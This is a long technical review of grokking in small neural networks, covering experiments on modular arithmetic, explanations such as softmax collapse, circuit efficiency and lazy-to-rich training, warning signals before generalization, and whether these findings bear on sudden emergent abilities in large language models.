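# Grokking in Small Networks as a Model of Sudden Capability Jumps

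## What grokking is and how sudden it is

Grokking sometimes occurs when researchers train a small neural network. The network gets all of its practice examples right early on, does no better than guessing on new examples for a long time, and then learns to get those right as well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*. Writers on AI risk soon cited the result as a precedent for abilities that arrive without warning, so it matters how abrupt the change is.

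### A table with blank cells

An example task is addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock, so 60 + 50 makes 13. The full addition table has 97 rows and 97 columns, or 9,409 cells. The experimenter blanks out half of the cells at random and trains the network on those that still show their answers, which are called the training set. The blank cells are the test set, which the experimenter uses only to check whether the network has learned the rule.

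The network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in two symbols and gives a score to each of the 97 possible answers. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network puts little probability on the right answers. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of cells for which the top-scoring answer is correct. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 1%.

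A network can fit the training cells either by memorizing each one or by finding the rule that also fills in the blanks. Training accuracy is perfect either way. Experimenters often add weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero and so favours solutions with small weights. Weight decay is a form of regularization, the general term for methods that discourage a network from fitting its training set too closely.

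Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. They tried about a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations in S5, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. They encoded every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network memorized the training examples but never generalized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

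In their main run, they trained the network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell.

That late fall is easy to confuse with double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again, an effect best known from increasing model size. Grokking is a delay over training steps in a model of fixed size, and test accuracy shows no early improvement, staying at chance until the late rise.

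### How steep the climb is

The rise looks sudden on the published plot because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Every tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width, so the climb from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is half as wide as the flat stretch from 1,000 to 100,000, even though it covers about nine times as many steps.

Give every step equal space and the proportions turn over. Memorization then fills the first 0.1% of the run, the flat stretch the next 9.9%, and the climb the remaining 90%. The climb lasted about nine times as long as the wait before it. These endpoints are rough, and much of the height may have come in a shorter burst somewhere inside those 900,000 steps. Still, a climb squeezed into a third of that stretch would have lasted three times as long as the wait. (Power and colleagues write that test accuracy left chance only after 1,000 times as many steps as memorization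 took. By the figures on their own plot, 1,000 is roughly the ratio for finishing the climb, and the ratio for starting it is closer to 100.)

Other runs are much shorter. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It had memorized its training set by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and generalized after about 10,000 of its 40,000 epochs. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) introduces the phenomenon with a run plotted on a linear axis. Performance plateaus from epoch 1,000 to 4,000, then climbs until about epoch 8,000, so here too the climb can take as long as the plateau.

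Measuring grokking by accuracy makes it look somewhat steeper. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so a smoothly shrinking error doesn't raise it until the error crosses a threshold. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) works out the whole course of training for linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. It finds that the sharp rise in accuracy can be an artifact of the measure rather than a switch from memorizing to understanding. Transformers are more complicated, but researchers have also found that they make progress before test accuracy rises.

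The delay itself is better established. Anyone who stopped the division run at step 50,000 would have had good reason to conclude that the network had memorized the half of the table it was trained on and would never generalize.

### The training set has to be barely big enough

The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table is in the training set. Power and colleagues measured this on S5, whose table has 14,400 cells. When the training set held around 25 to 30% of the cells, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Those increases compound, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by between 1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6. A network that needed 50,000 steps would then need about 270,000 to 380,000. The time to memorize stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, got shorter.

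*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) later reported a gentler slope, based on a formula fitted to 297 runs that grokked. In that formula, doubling the training fraction cuts the time about fourfold, so the drop from 30% to 25% would add only about 45%. The gap between this and the S5 figure is not very surprising, because the S5 figure describes training sets just above the smallest size that works at all, while the formula averages over a wider range, leaves out the runs that never generalized, and leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

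With ample data, the training and test curves rise more or less together, so there is little grokking. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that experimenters usually pick a small training set, just large enough for the network to generalize, because the delay is long there. The delay also depends on how the numbers are encoded. In the standard set-up, each number is a string of 113 digits, all zeros except for a single 1. When Prieto and colleagues replaced these strings with random 14-digit binary codes, which are harder to memorize, the delay in learning modular addition disappeared.

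### Whether grokking needs weight decay

Power and colleagues found that weight decay was the most effective intervention they tried. On S5, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the alternatives. But they turned it off for the division run to show how late generalization can begin. Nanda and colleagues, who trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, later reported that their networks did not grok without regularization. The literature remains split, with Bertolotti and Cazzola listing eight works that find weight decay unnecessary and three that find it necessary.

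The best explanation of the conflict so far comes from Prieto and colleagues, and it is a mundane one: rounding error.

The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The loss is minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Once the network has every training cell right, it can lower the loss further without learning anything, by scaling up all its scores by the same factor. This leaves the top answer unchanged for every cell, training or test, and moves its probability closer to 1 on the training cells. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. They found that after memorization the weight updates align strongly with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would mean perfect alignment). The updates therefore mostly inflate the scores, which delays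 generalization.

The inflation can also stop learning altogether. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score is about 16 higher than the others, their terms are rounded away in the softmax sum, the computed loss is exactly zero, and that training example no longer pushes the right answer's score up. Prieto and colleagues named this failure softmax collapse. A small training set is easy to memorize, so the collapse comes early, sometimes before test accuracy has changed at all. With a larger training set, generalization starts before the collapse.

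They checked the account by intervening at each point:

- Higher-precision arithmetic postponed the collapse and let test accuracy climb further.
- A replacement for the softmax that grows linearly instead of exponentially produced grokking with no weight decay, on 40% of the table, where the ordinary softmax had left the network at chance.
- A modified optimizer removed from each update the part that merely scales up the existing weights, and with it the delay. One such run reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

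Weight decay, on this view, works because it pulls the weights back along the same direction in which they inflate.

So the division run probably generalized without weight decay because half a table is enough data for generalization to start before the arithmetic fails, while Nanda's networks did not because 30% is too little. This is an inference, since Prieto and colleagues did not rerun the division experiment and the two set-ups differ in other ways. For instance, Nanda's networks processed the entire training set at every step, while Power and colleagues normally used small random batches. But the explanation fits what both teams saw, and there is theoretical support for it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that delayed generalization can occur without weight decay, although regularization changes the delay and can make a given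 level of test performance unattainable.

The best amount of weight decay varies widely between setups. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best setting for a transformer was 5,000 times the best setting for a plain layered network trained with a different optimizer. In the plain network, a setting in the middle of the range worked best, and results worsened sharply with more or less weight decay.

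### Switching it on and off

Before the rounding-error account, one influential explanation was based on the overall size of the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) measured the lowest training loss a network could reach at each overall weight size, and the corresponding test loss. Training loss was L-shaped, high for small weights and then flat near zero. Test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at a moderate size. A network that starts with oversized weights therefore finds a memorizing solution nearby, and only weight decay slowly moves it away. If weight decay acts alone, the time to generalize should be inversely proportional to its strength, as it was in their toy network.

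Liu and colleagues used the theory to produce grokking deliberately. They cut MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from 60,000 training images to 1,000 and enlarged the network's initial weights. Test accuracy then improved long after training accuracy had. With 1,000 film reviews and initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted its training set within 100 steps and started to generalize around step 1,000, though without a sharp jump. They found a similar delay on a dataset of molecules. Networks with ordinary initial weights did not grok on the reviews or the molecules. They also nearly eliminated grokking on arithmetic by holding the weights at a fixed small size throughout training.

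How far this extends grokking beyond arithmetic is open to doubt. Liu and colleagues concede that enlarging the initial weights seems "a bit artificial". *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed, and that the known cases on other kinds of data relied on greatly inflated initial weights. Prieto and colleagues, however, cite reports of grokking in vision and language tasks. Their experiments also undercut part of the *Omnigrok* explanation. Shrinking weights can cause grokking but are not required for it, since with the modified softmax the weights grew substantially while the network generalized.

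### Single runs are weak evidence

Much of the early evidence comes from individual training runs, and *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) shows how misleading these can be. Ootani trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights many times, using different random seeds, which set things like the order of the examples, and counted how often it reached 70% test accuracy. On addition modulo 10, with 80% of the table used for training, the success rate was 20% with no weight decay, rose to 27% and then 90% as weight decay increased, and fell to 0% at the strongest setting.

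Ootani then changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds the sums. Of 300 seeds, 49 switched between success and failure. The number of successes hardly changed (74 against 81), so rounding affected which runs generalized but had no detectable effect on how many did. Three striking effects Ootani had seen in single runs, including a task the network seemed unable ever to solve, turned out to be artifacts of the particular seed or setting.

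In this tiny model, memorization came only slightly before generalization, so many of the "grokked" runs lack the long delay that defines the phenomenon. An addition table modulo 10 also has only 100 cells, which leaves 20 for testing. The exact rates are probably a poor guide to larger networks. The warning about single runs carries over better, and it also applies to the division run.

A network that has grokked may later lose much of its ability to generalize. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated two classic experiments but trained far beyond the usual stopping point, for up to ten million steps. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but test accuracy fell from an average of 97% to 68% on modular addition and to about 50% on MNIST, where the network started with enlarged weights and trained on 1,000 images without weight decay. These drops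 are smaller than the fall "back to chance" described in the abstract, since chance on MNIST would be 10%. With a little weight decay, test accuracy on MNIST slipped only slightly and then held near its peak.

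## What happens inside the network before the jump

Between memorization and the jump, training accuracy and test accuracy are both flat, so neither shows whether the network is still changing. Nanda and colleagues answered this by working out how a finished network adds, then looking for parts of that method in copies saved earlier in training. They mainly studied a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 with a weight decay of 1.

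### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number a as a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 14, increasing a by 1 moves the point 14/113 of the way round the circle, or about 45°. After 113 increases, the point has made exactly 14 full turns and is back where it started, just as counting modulo 113 returns to the same number after 113 steps. Adding two numbers modulo 113 therefore amounts to adding their angles.

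For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, leaving out full turns, 100 is at about 140° and 50 is at about 70°. These angles add up to about 210°, which is the angle for 37.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles, which it combines using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching identity gives the sine. The attention and neuron layers compute the products, and the final layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

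With only one frequency, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, while 29 and 45 both score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Both 29 and 45 score −0.99 at frequency 35, for example. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 totals 5, while 29 and 45 total about 1.4 each and 38 totals about −1.97.

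There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the sines and cosines of the key frequencies from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing. Four networks with other random seeds used the same method, each with its own three or four frequencies.

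### Watching the circuit form

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly before a visible jump in performance and is causally linked to it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* using a different puzzle, sparse parity. The network sees a string of bits and must work out whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. Its error stays flat and then drops abruptly. Their analysis showed that training continually strengthens the correct solution rather than finding it by chance, but this progress isn't visible in the loss or error.

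Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures for modular addition out of the finished circuit, the part of the network that does the rotating:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the key frequencies in the network's scores and deletes the rest. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the job alone.
- **Excluded loss** deletes the key frequencies and keeps the rest, and uses only the training set. Memorized answers are spread over all frequencies, so losing five hardly hurts them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

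With these measures, they divided the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat and high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The circuit was therefore in place before test loss dropped. The loss dropped during cleanup, when weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers.

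*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified model to show why a partly formed circuit does not produce moderately good test results. The model replaces the network with two lookup tables. One holds the right answer for every cell, and the other holds right answers for the training cells but confidently wrong ones for the test cells. The model multiplies each table's output by an adjustable strength and adds the results.

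The tables agree on training cells, so strength can move from one to the other without any visible effect. On test cells they disagree, and the network gives the wrong answer until the general table becomes the stronger one. Test accuracy then jumps from 0 to 100%, although both strengths have been changing smoothly. A real network's memorized noise presumably varies from cell to cell, which would spread the jump over a longer period of training. Nanda and colleagues saw the same effect in their own network. When they removed the noise by keeping only the key frequencies, the network generalized earlier than the intact one.

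### Gradual in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. The order of events supports this, since the circuit took some 8,000 epochs to form and excluded loss rose before test loss fell. But their conclusion describes the speed less well, because the changes inside the network also accelerate. Restricted loss bends when grokking begins. The weights shrink faster during cleanup, and they concentrate sharply on a few frequencies only in that phase.

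An experiment in the appendix of Nanda and colleagues' paper shows that scarce data causes the delay in grokking, but that learning can be abrupt even without a delay. They trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with newly generated problems at every step. The network almost never saw the same problem twice, so it had nothing to memorize. Training loss and test loss fell together, but still in steep drops, as the network learned one digit of the answer after another. When they limited the network to 700 examples, a gap between training and test loss appeared.

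The progress measures also depend on hindsight, because the key frequencies differ from run to run and Nanda and colleagues read them off the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that doesn't need the finished network. It computes excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest, but it still requires knowing that the solution is made of waves.

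Researchers can use a rising curve to forecast the jump only if they know how high the curve will be when the jump happens. Nanda and colleagues say they have no such threshold and cannot predict the timing in advance.

### Why the delay is so long

Weight decay drove grokking in these networks. Reducing it slowed grokking, and without it, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

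Varma and colleagues explain this through efficiency, meaning how large a score a circuit produces for a given size of weights. A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The rotating circuit handles new examples without any change, so above some critical training set size it is the more efficient of the two, and weight decay shifts strength towards it. The delay arises because the rotating circuit is also slower to learn. In the two-table model, making both tables equally quick to learn removed the delay.

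This account predicts that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorizing if it is trained further on a subset of the same data below the critical size. Memorizing is more efficient on so little data, so the network should switch even though it has seen nothing new. Varma and colleagues ran the experiment and test accuracy did collapse, an effect they named ungrokking. With training sets close to the critical size, they also found networks that generalized late and only partly, in one case to 83% test accuracy.

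Successful predictions of this kind are rare in the study of grokking, and they are good evidence that the two circuits compete. They are weaker evidence about the length of the delay, because the account assumes that the general circuit forms slowly and doesn't explain why.

This explanation also depends on weight decay, but grokking can occur without it. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced grokking on modular arithmetic in a two-layer network with no weight decay, and the network's weights grew during training. Nanda and colleagues also got grokking when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

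Kumar and colleagues propose a different cause. A network can often fit its training set while its weights barely move. It then behaves almost like a linear model:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ stands for the initial weights, x for the input and ∇f for the rate at which the output changes with each weight. In this "lazy" regime, the network only recombines its initial features. If those features suit the task badly, the network fits the training set but fails on the test set. It generalizes only once it enters the "rich" regime, in which the features themselves change.

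In this theory, multiplying the network's output by a constant controls the delay. With a large constant, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training set, so the network stays lazy for longer. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger constant lengthened the delay and a small one eliminated it. They also found that adjusting the constant made grokking fade away in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used. The theory also explains that the oversized initial weights used in *Omnigrok* produce grokking because they make a network lazy too.

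Features change before the jump, although the theory, taken strictly, implies that they don't. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) splits each network into its final layer and everything before it, then measures how cleanly the earlier layers separate inputs with different answers. Its measure, the critical dimension, is roughly the smallest number of dimensions onto which one can randomly project the network's internal representation and still have an even chance of separating the answers with flat boundaries. A lower critical dimension means better separation.

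In experiments on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity, between 20 and 80% of the total improvement in the network's features on training examples came before test accuracy began to rise, as did 5 to 50% of the improvement on test examples. The network was therefore already learning features before the jump, but slowly. The final layer adapted much faster, and mostly to the training set.

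By the same measurements, the internal representation in the handwritten-digit example from *Omnigrok* got worse during the delay before the jump. The delay also disappeared under ordinary training conditions. It therefore probably has a different cause from grokking on modular addition.

The efficiency and laziness explanations can be reconciled. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich one, which weight decay can trigger or speed up. On that reading, laziness explains why the network does not start at the efficient solution that weight decay pushes it towards. It remains unsettled how far the size of the weights is itself a cause of grokking, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link as unclear.

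Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, treat it as the main cause and derive a formula. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, so their total squared size V falls roughly exponentially from its level at memorization to its level after grokking. The delay is the time this takes:

delay ≈ (1/γ) × log(V at memorization / V after grokking)

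The rate γ is at least the learning rate (the size of each training step) multiplied by the weight decay. The theorem fixes the delay only up to a constant factor. Most of the 293 runs were on modular addition, and the delay varied inversely with both the learning rate and the weight decay, so doubling the weight decay roughly halved the delay. In 15 runs on sparse parity, the weights ended up larger than they were at memorization and there was no delay, as the theory predicts.

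The formula predicts the delay in a single run poorly. Estimates made at the moment of memorization were off by 34.6% on average. Truong and colleagues list the predicted and actual delays for ten runs at a single setting, where the average error is about 31%. Guessing the average delay of those ten runs, 1,000 steps, every time would have given an error of only 12%. The formula is more useful for adapting an estimate from one setting to another. It implies an infinite delay when weight decay is zero, so it can't account for networks that grok without weight decay.

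### Attempts at advance warning

Several measures from 2026 don't require the finished circuit. One of them, the critical dimension, needs labelled examples but no knowledge of the rule, and it works across different tasks. Chou and colleagues offer it as a diagnosis of how training is going, not as a forecast, and they don't specify a level at which generalization should begin.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) defines a warning signal for grokking. It groups held-out examples by their correct answer, then divides the distance between the groups in the network's second-to-last layer by the spread within them. The warning triggers when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. This method requires held-out data with answers, but not knowledge of the algorithm the network learns. On multiplication modulo 97, with 30% of the table used for training, the warning came before 95% test accuracy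 in all eight runs, by 950 steps on average (standard deviation 250). Those networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900.

The alarm's lead disappeared when the training set was larger. With 40% of the table, the alarm came 500 steps after grokking, and with 50% it coincided with grokking. These networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so an alarm that takes its baseline at step 3,000 could not have given useful warning. Golwala attributes the lost lead to the network reorganizing and generalizing at nearly the same time when data is ample, which may also be true.

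A more serious limitation is that the alarm doesn't indicate how soon grokking will follow. Golwala stopped five runs 200 steps after it went off and found test accuracies from 7.1% to 99.3%. Still, the alarm does seem to mark an important point in training. Cutting weight decay to a tenth of its value at that point delayed grokking from about step 5,600 to about step 16,300, on average over three seeds.

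The least demanding method, from Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), needs neither held-out data nor knowledge of the task. Xu applies the updates from two batches of training examples in both orders and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. The order would make no difference on a flat loss surface, so this gap, or "defect", indicates how curved the surface is. Xu dates the onset of the defect to when it exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed minimum.

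Xu trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, four of which grokked. In all 12 runs of those four (three seeds each), the defect began to rise sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. When Xu varied the learning rate, this lead time grew in proportion to the grokking time raised to the power 1.27, so the warning came proportionally earlier in slower runs. At the lowest learning rate, the rise began within the first 5% of the time to grokking.

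That power law can't hold for much slower runs. Its exponent is above 1, so the lead takes up a larger share of the grokking time as runs get slower, and that share was already 95% and can't exceed 100%. The warning is also of limited use for prediction, because it comes almost at the start of the wait, and using it to predict when grokking will happen would require already knowing the grokking time.

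The defect also can't be used early in training to predict which runs will grok. It grew to between 30 and 50 times its early level in the two operations that never generalized, and eventually more than 500-fold in the other four, but the early curves overlapped and Xu could tell the groups apart only in retrospect. When Xu confined the updates to the few directions in which the weights had mostly been moving, no network grokked. Confining them to equally few random directions also prevented grokking, but a partial restriction delayed it only when it used the learned directions. Pushing the weights along the high-curvature directions didn't bring grokking forward in any of 27 runs. Xu concludes that the onset of curvature is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

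## From small networks to emergent abilities in language models

In January 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used grokking to argue that extrapolating trends is an unreliable way to predict AI. Steinhardt listed four cases in which increasing something had produced a different kind of result. Cheap storage made it practical for machines to learn from data, and faster hardware later did the same for deep neural networks. Larger language models could learn a task from a few examples, and small networks grokked when trained for long enough. Steinhardt dated the four cases to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so breaks in trend seemed to be getting more common. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence of that, and Steinhardt conceded that the list probably suffered from selection bias and favoured recent events.

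A year later Steinhardt co-wrote, with Nanda and Chan, the paper that described grokking as gradual. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because extrapolating test accuracy would still have failed to predict the jump in their network, and they derived the measures that did show progress from the finished circuit.

The broader inference from grokking to large models has three parts:

1. Grokking is abrupt.
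2. Large models learn in the same way.
3. Large models will therefore gain abilities abruptly.

The first premise holds for test accuracy in many runs, but less well for what happens inside the network. Most of the doubt concerns the second premise. The argument also has a gap, because the best-known jumps in large models don't happen during training.

### Training steps and model scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They adapted their general notion of emergence from Steinhardt. Three-digit addition is a typical example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored 1% on this task with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

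Each of those scores comes from a separate model that has finished training, whereas a grokking curve tracks one model during training. The addition scores therefore don't show how suddenly any single model learned to add. The last two models also differ 13-fold in size, and scores could have risen steeply or gradually between those sizes.

The two kinds of jump could still be connected. Suppose an ability appears suddenly and late in training, but sooner in larger models. If every model stops training at the same step, only those above a certain size will have the ability, so a delay in training will appear as a jump across model sizes. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, find it natural to extend the idea of emergence from scale to training, since a small model trained on more data can outperform a larger one trained on less. This makes the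 connection plausible but doesn't establish it. Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, an online dialogue, leave open whether sudden gains from scale share a mechanism with grokking in small networks.

Even without that connection, emergent abilities can prove forecasts wrong. Wei and colleagues report that the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context when given a single example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM beat chance with about eight times as much computation and without redesigning either.

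### Two ways for a jump to be gradual

Writers who say that a jump is "really gradual" may mean that the jump comes from the scoring, or that the behaviour really does jump but a mechanism inside the network had been growing unseen.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, make the case for the scoring. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, then

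accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The first 30 points of improvement in per-token accuracy add 11 points to the score, and the next 15 add 49. The weakest model would probably also score zero on a test of 100 questions, since it gets only one answer in a thousand right. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

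"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" re-scored answers from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the scoring counted how many tokens needed changing instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jump in scores became a steady improvement. With the strict scoring but more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The re-scoring is better evidence than the 92% figure, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common those two metrics are in BIG-Bench.

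Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still close to random. But they pointed out that this improvement did not explain why the scores jumped or let them predict the scale at which the jump would happen.

The scoring argument can't explain the suddenness of grokking. Test loss is a continuous measure, yet it also dropped suddenly in Nanda's network, so replacing a right-or-wrong score with a continuous one would not remove the drop. The circuit, however, grew gradually, which is progress in the second sense.

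Boaz Barak, a co-author of the earlier sparse-parity study, discussed both effects in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, published on Windows on Theory in December 2023. He compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases smoothly with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

Barak doesn't conclude that emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that need long chains of reasoning, require every step to be right, so the strict score is the one that matters to the user. Giving partial credit also requires knowing how to divide the task into parts, and often nobody does until a model has solved it. Developers may therefore predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will solve with ten times the computation. This seems right, and it makes the scoring argument less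 useful for forecasting performance on tasks that no model can yet do than for explaining the jump on three-digit addition, where the parts are obvious.

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling language models' sudden new abilities "emergent". In complexity science, emergence means that a system has reorganized so that a new and much shorter description predicts its behaviour, and the change need not be sudden. By that standard, the rotating circuit for modular addition is a better example of emergence than a jump in a benchmark score, because a handful of frequencies can describe the circuit.

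### Smooth curves made of small jumps

The loss of a large language model usually falls smoothly during training, which seems to be evidence against sudden learning. Nanda and Lieberum speculated that the smooth curve is a sum of many small, abrupt transitions, one for each circuit.

Their main evidence is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" appears early in a passage, split into the tokens D, urs and ley. When the model reaches another D, the circuit finds the earlier one and predicts the token that followed it, urs. This takes two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. One head labels each token with the token before it, and the other searches those labels for a match with the current token.

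Neither head is much use without the other, so training does little to develop either at first. Once both exist in rough form, an improvement in one makes the other more useful, and learning accelerates. Nanda and Lieberum suspect that this happens in any circuit whose parts must work together.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Anthropic's researchers observed the transition in real language models. They found no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay that could have caused it, and they saw the same transition in small models trained on a second dataset. Nanda and Lieberum report that it appears in models of up to 13 billion weights. In a more controlled setting, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that the loss of small transformers dropped suddenly as the circuit formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. In *On the Emergence of Induction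 Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that in a simplified task, the time until the circuit forms grows with the square of the input length.

Nanda and Lieberum connect this to grokking with an experiment on random sequences that contain a repeated stretch. A two-layer transformer learned the task suddenly when data was unlimited, and grokked when trained with weight decay on only 512 examples. Five-digit addition showed the same pattern. Large models could therefore have sudden transitions without the delay seen in grokking.

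Averaging can also hide transitions. A network that had to learn ten token patterns went through ten separate transitions, but these came so close together that the total loss looked fairly smooth. In a large model, the loss averages over billions of predictions, and most circuits would affect only a few of them.

Induction heads are good evidence that one circuit forms abruptly in large models, but weaker evidence about circuits in general, since their unusually large effect on the loss helped researchers spot them. A few other cases exist, including a finding, cited in the review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), that attention patterns tracking syntax appear abruptly, followed by a drop in loss. The review also cites a theory that models learn discrete skills in order of how often they are needed.

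Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't imply that important abilities arrive suddenly. An ability that depends on one circuit could appear abruptly while the overall loss barely changes, but one that draws on hundreds of circuits, each with its own transition, should improve gradually. In a later self-review, Nanda says "true reasoning" is plausibly a mix of many circuits and not something a model will suddenly grok.

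In the same self-review, Nanda says that people overrate grokking as a picture of how language models learn. Nanda calls it "a fragile and transitionary state" that requires well-chosen settings and many passes over the same data. Nanda still sees hints in grokking that individual circuits form suddenly, but wants much more evidence from real models.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, had gone further in 2023, arguing that grokking is probably an unimportant side effect of poorly tuned training. The *Omnigrok* experiments nearly eliminated it on arithmetic by controlling the size of the weights, and developers of advanced AI would presumably tune their training well. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* repeats Pope's worry that results from such simplified domains won't carry over, and doesn't treat grokking as a practical concern in training frontier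 models. This is a strong objection to expecting long delays in large models, but it does little to weaken the many-transitions conjecture, which doesn't require a delay. Pope also accepted that larger systems go through sudden transitions, such as the formation of induction heads.

### Looking for grokking in pretraining

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, a long first stage in which they predict the next token of an enormous collection of text. They see most of that text about once. In the classic grokking experiment, a network trains on a small training set thousands of times, and there is a matching test set. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining therefore need substitutes for both.

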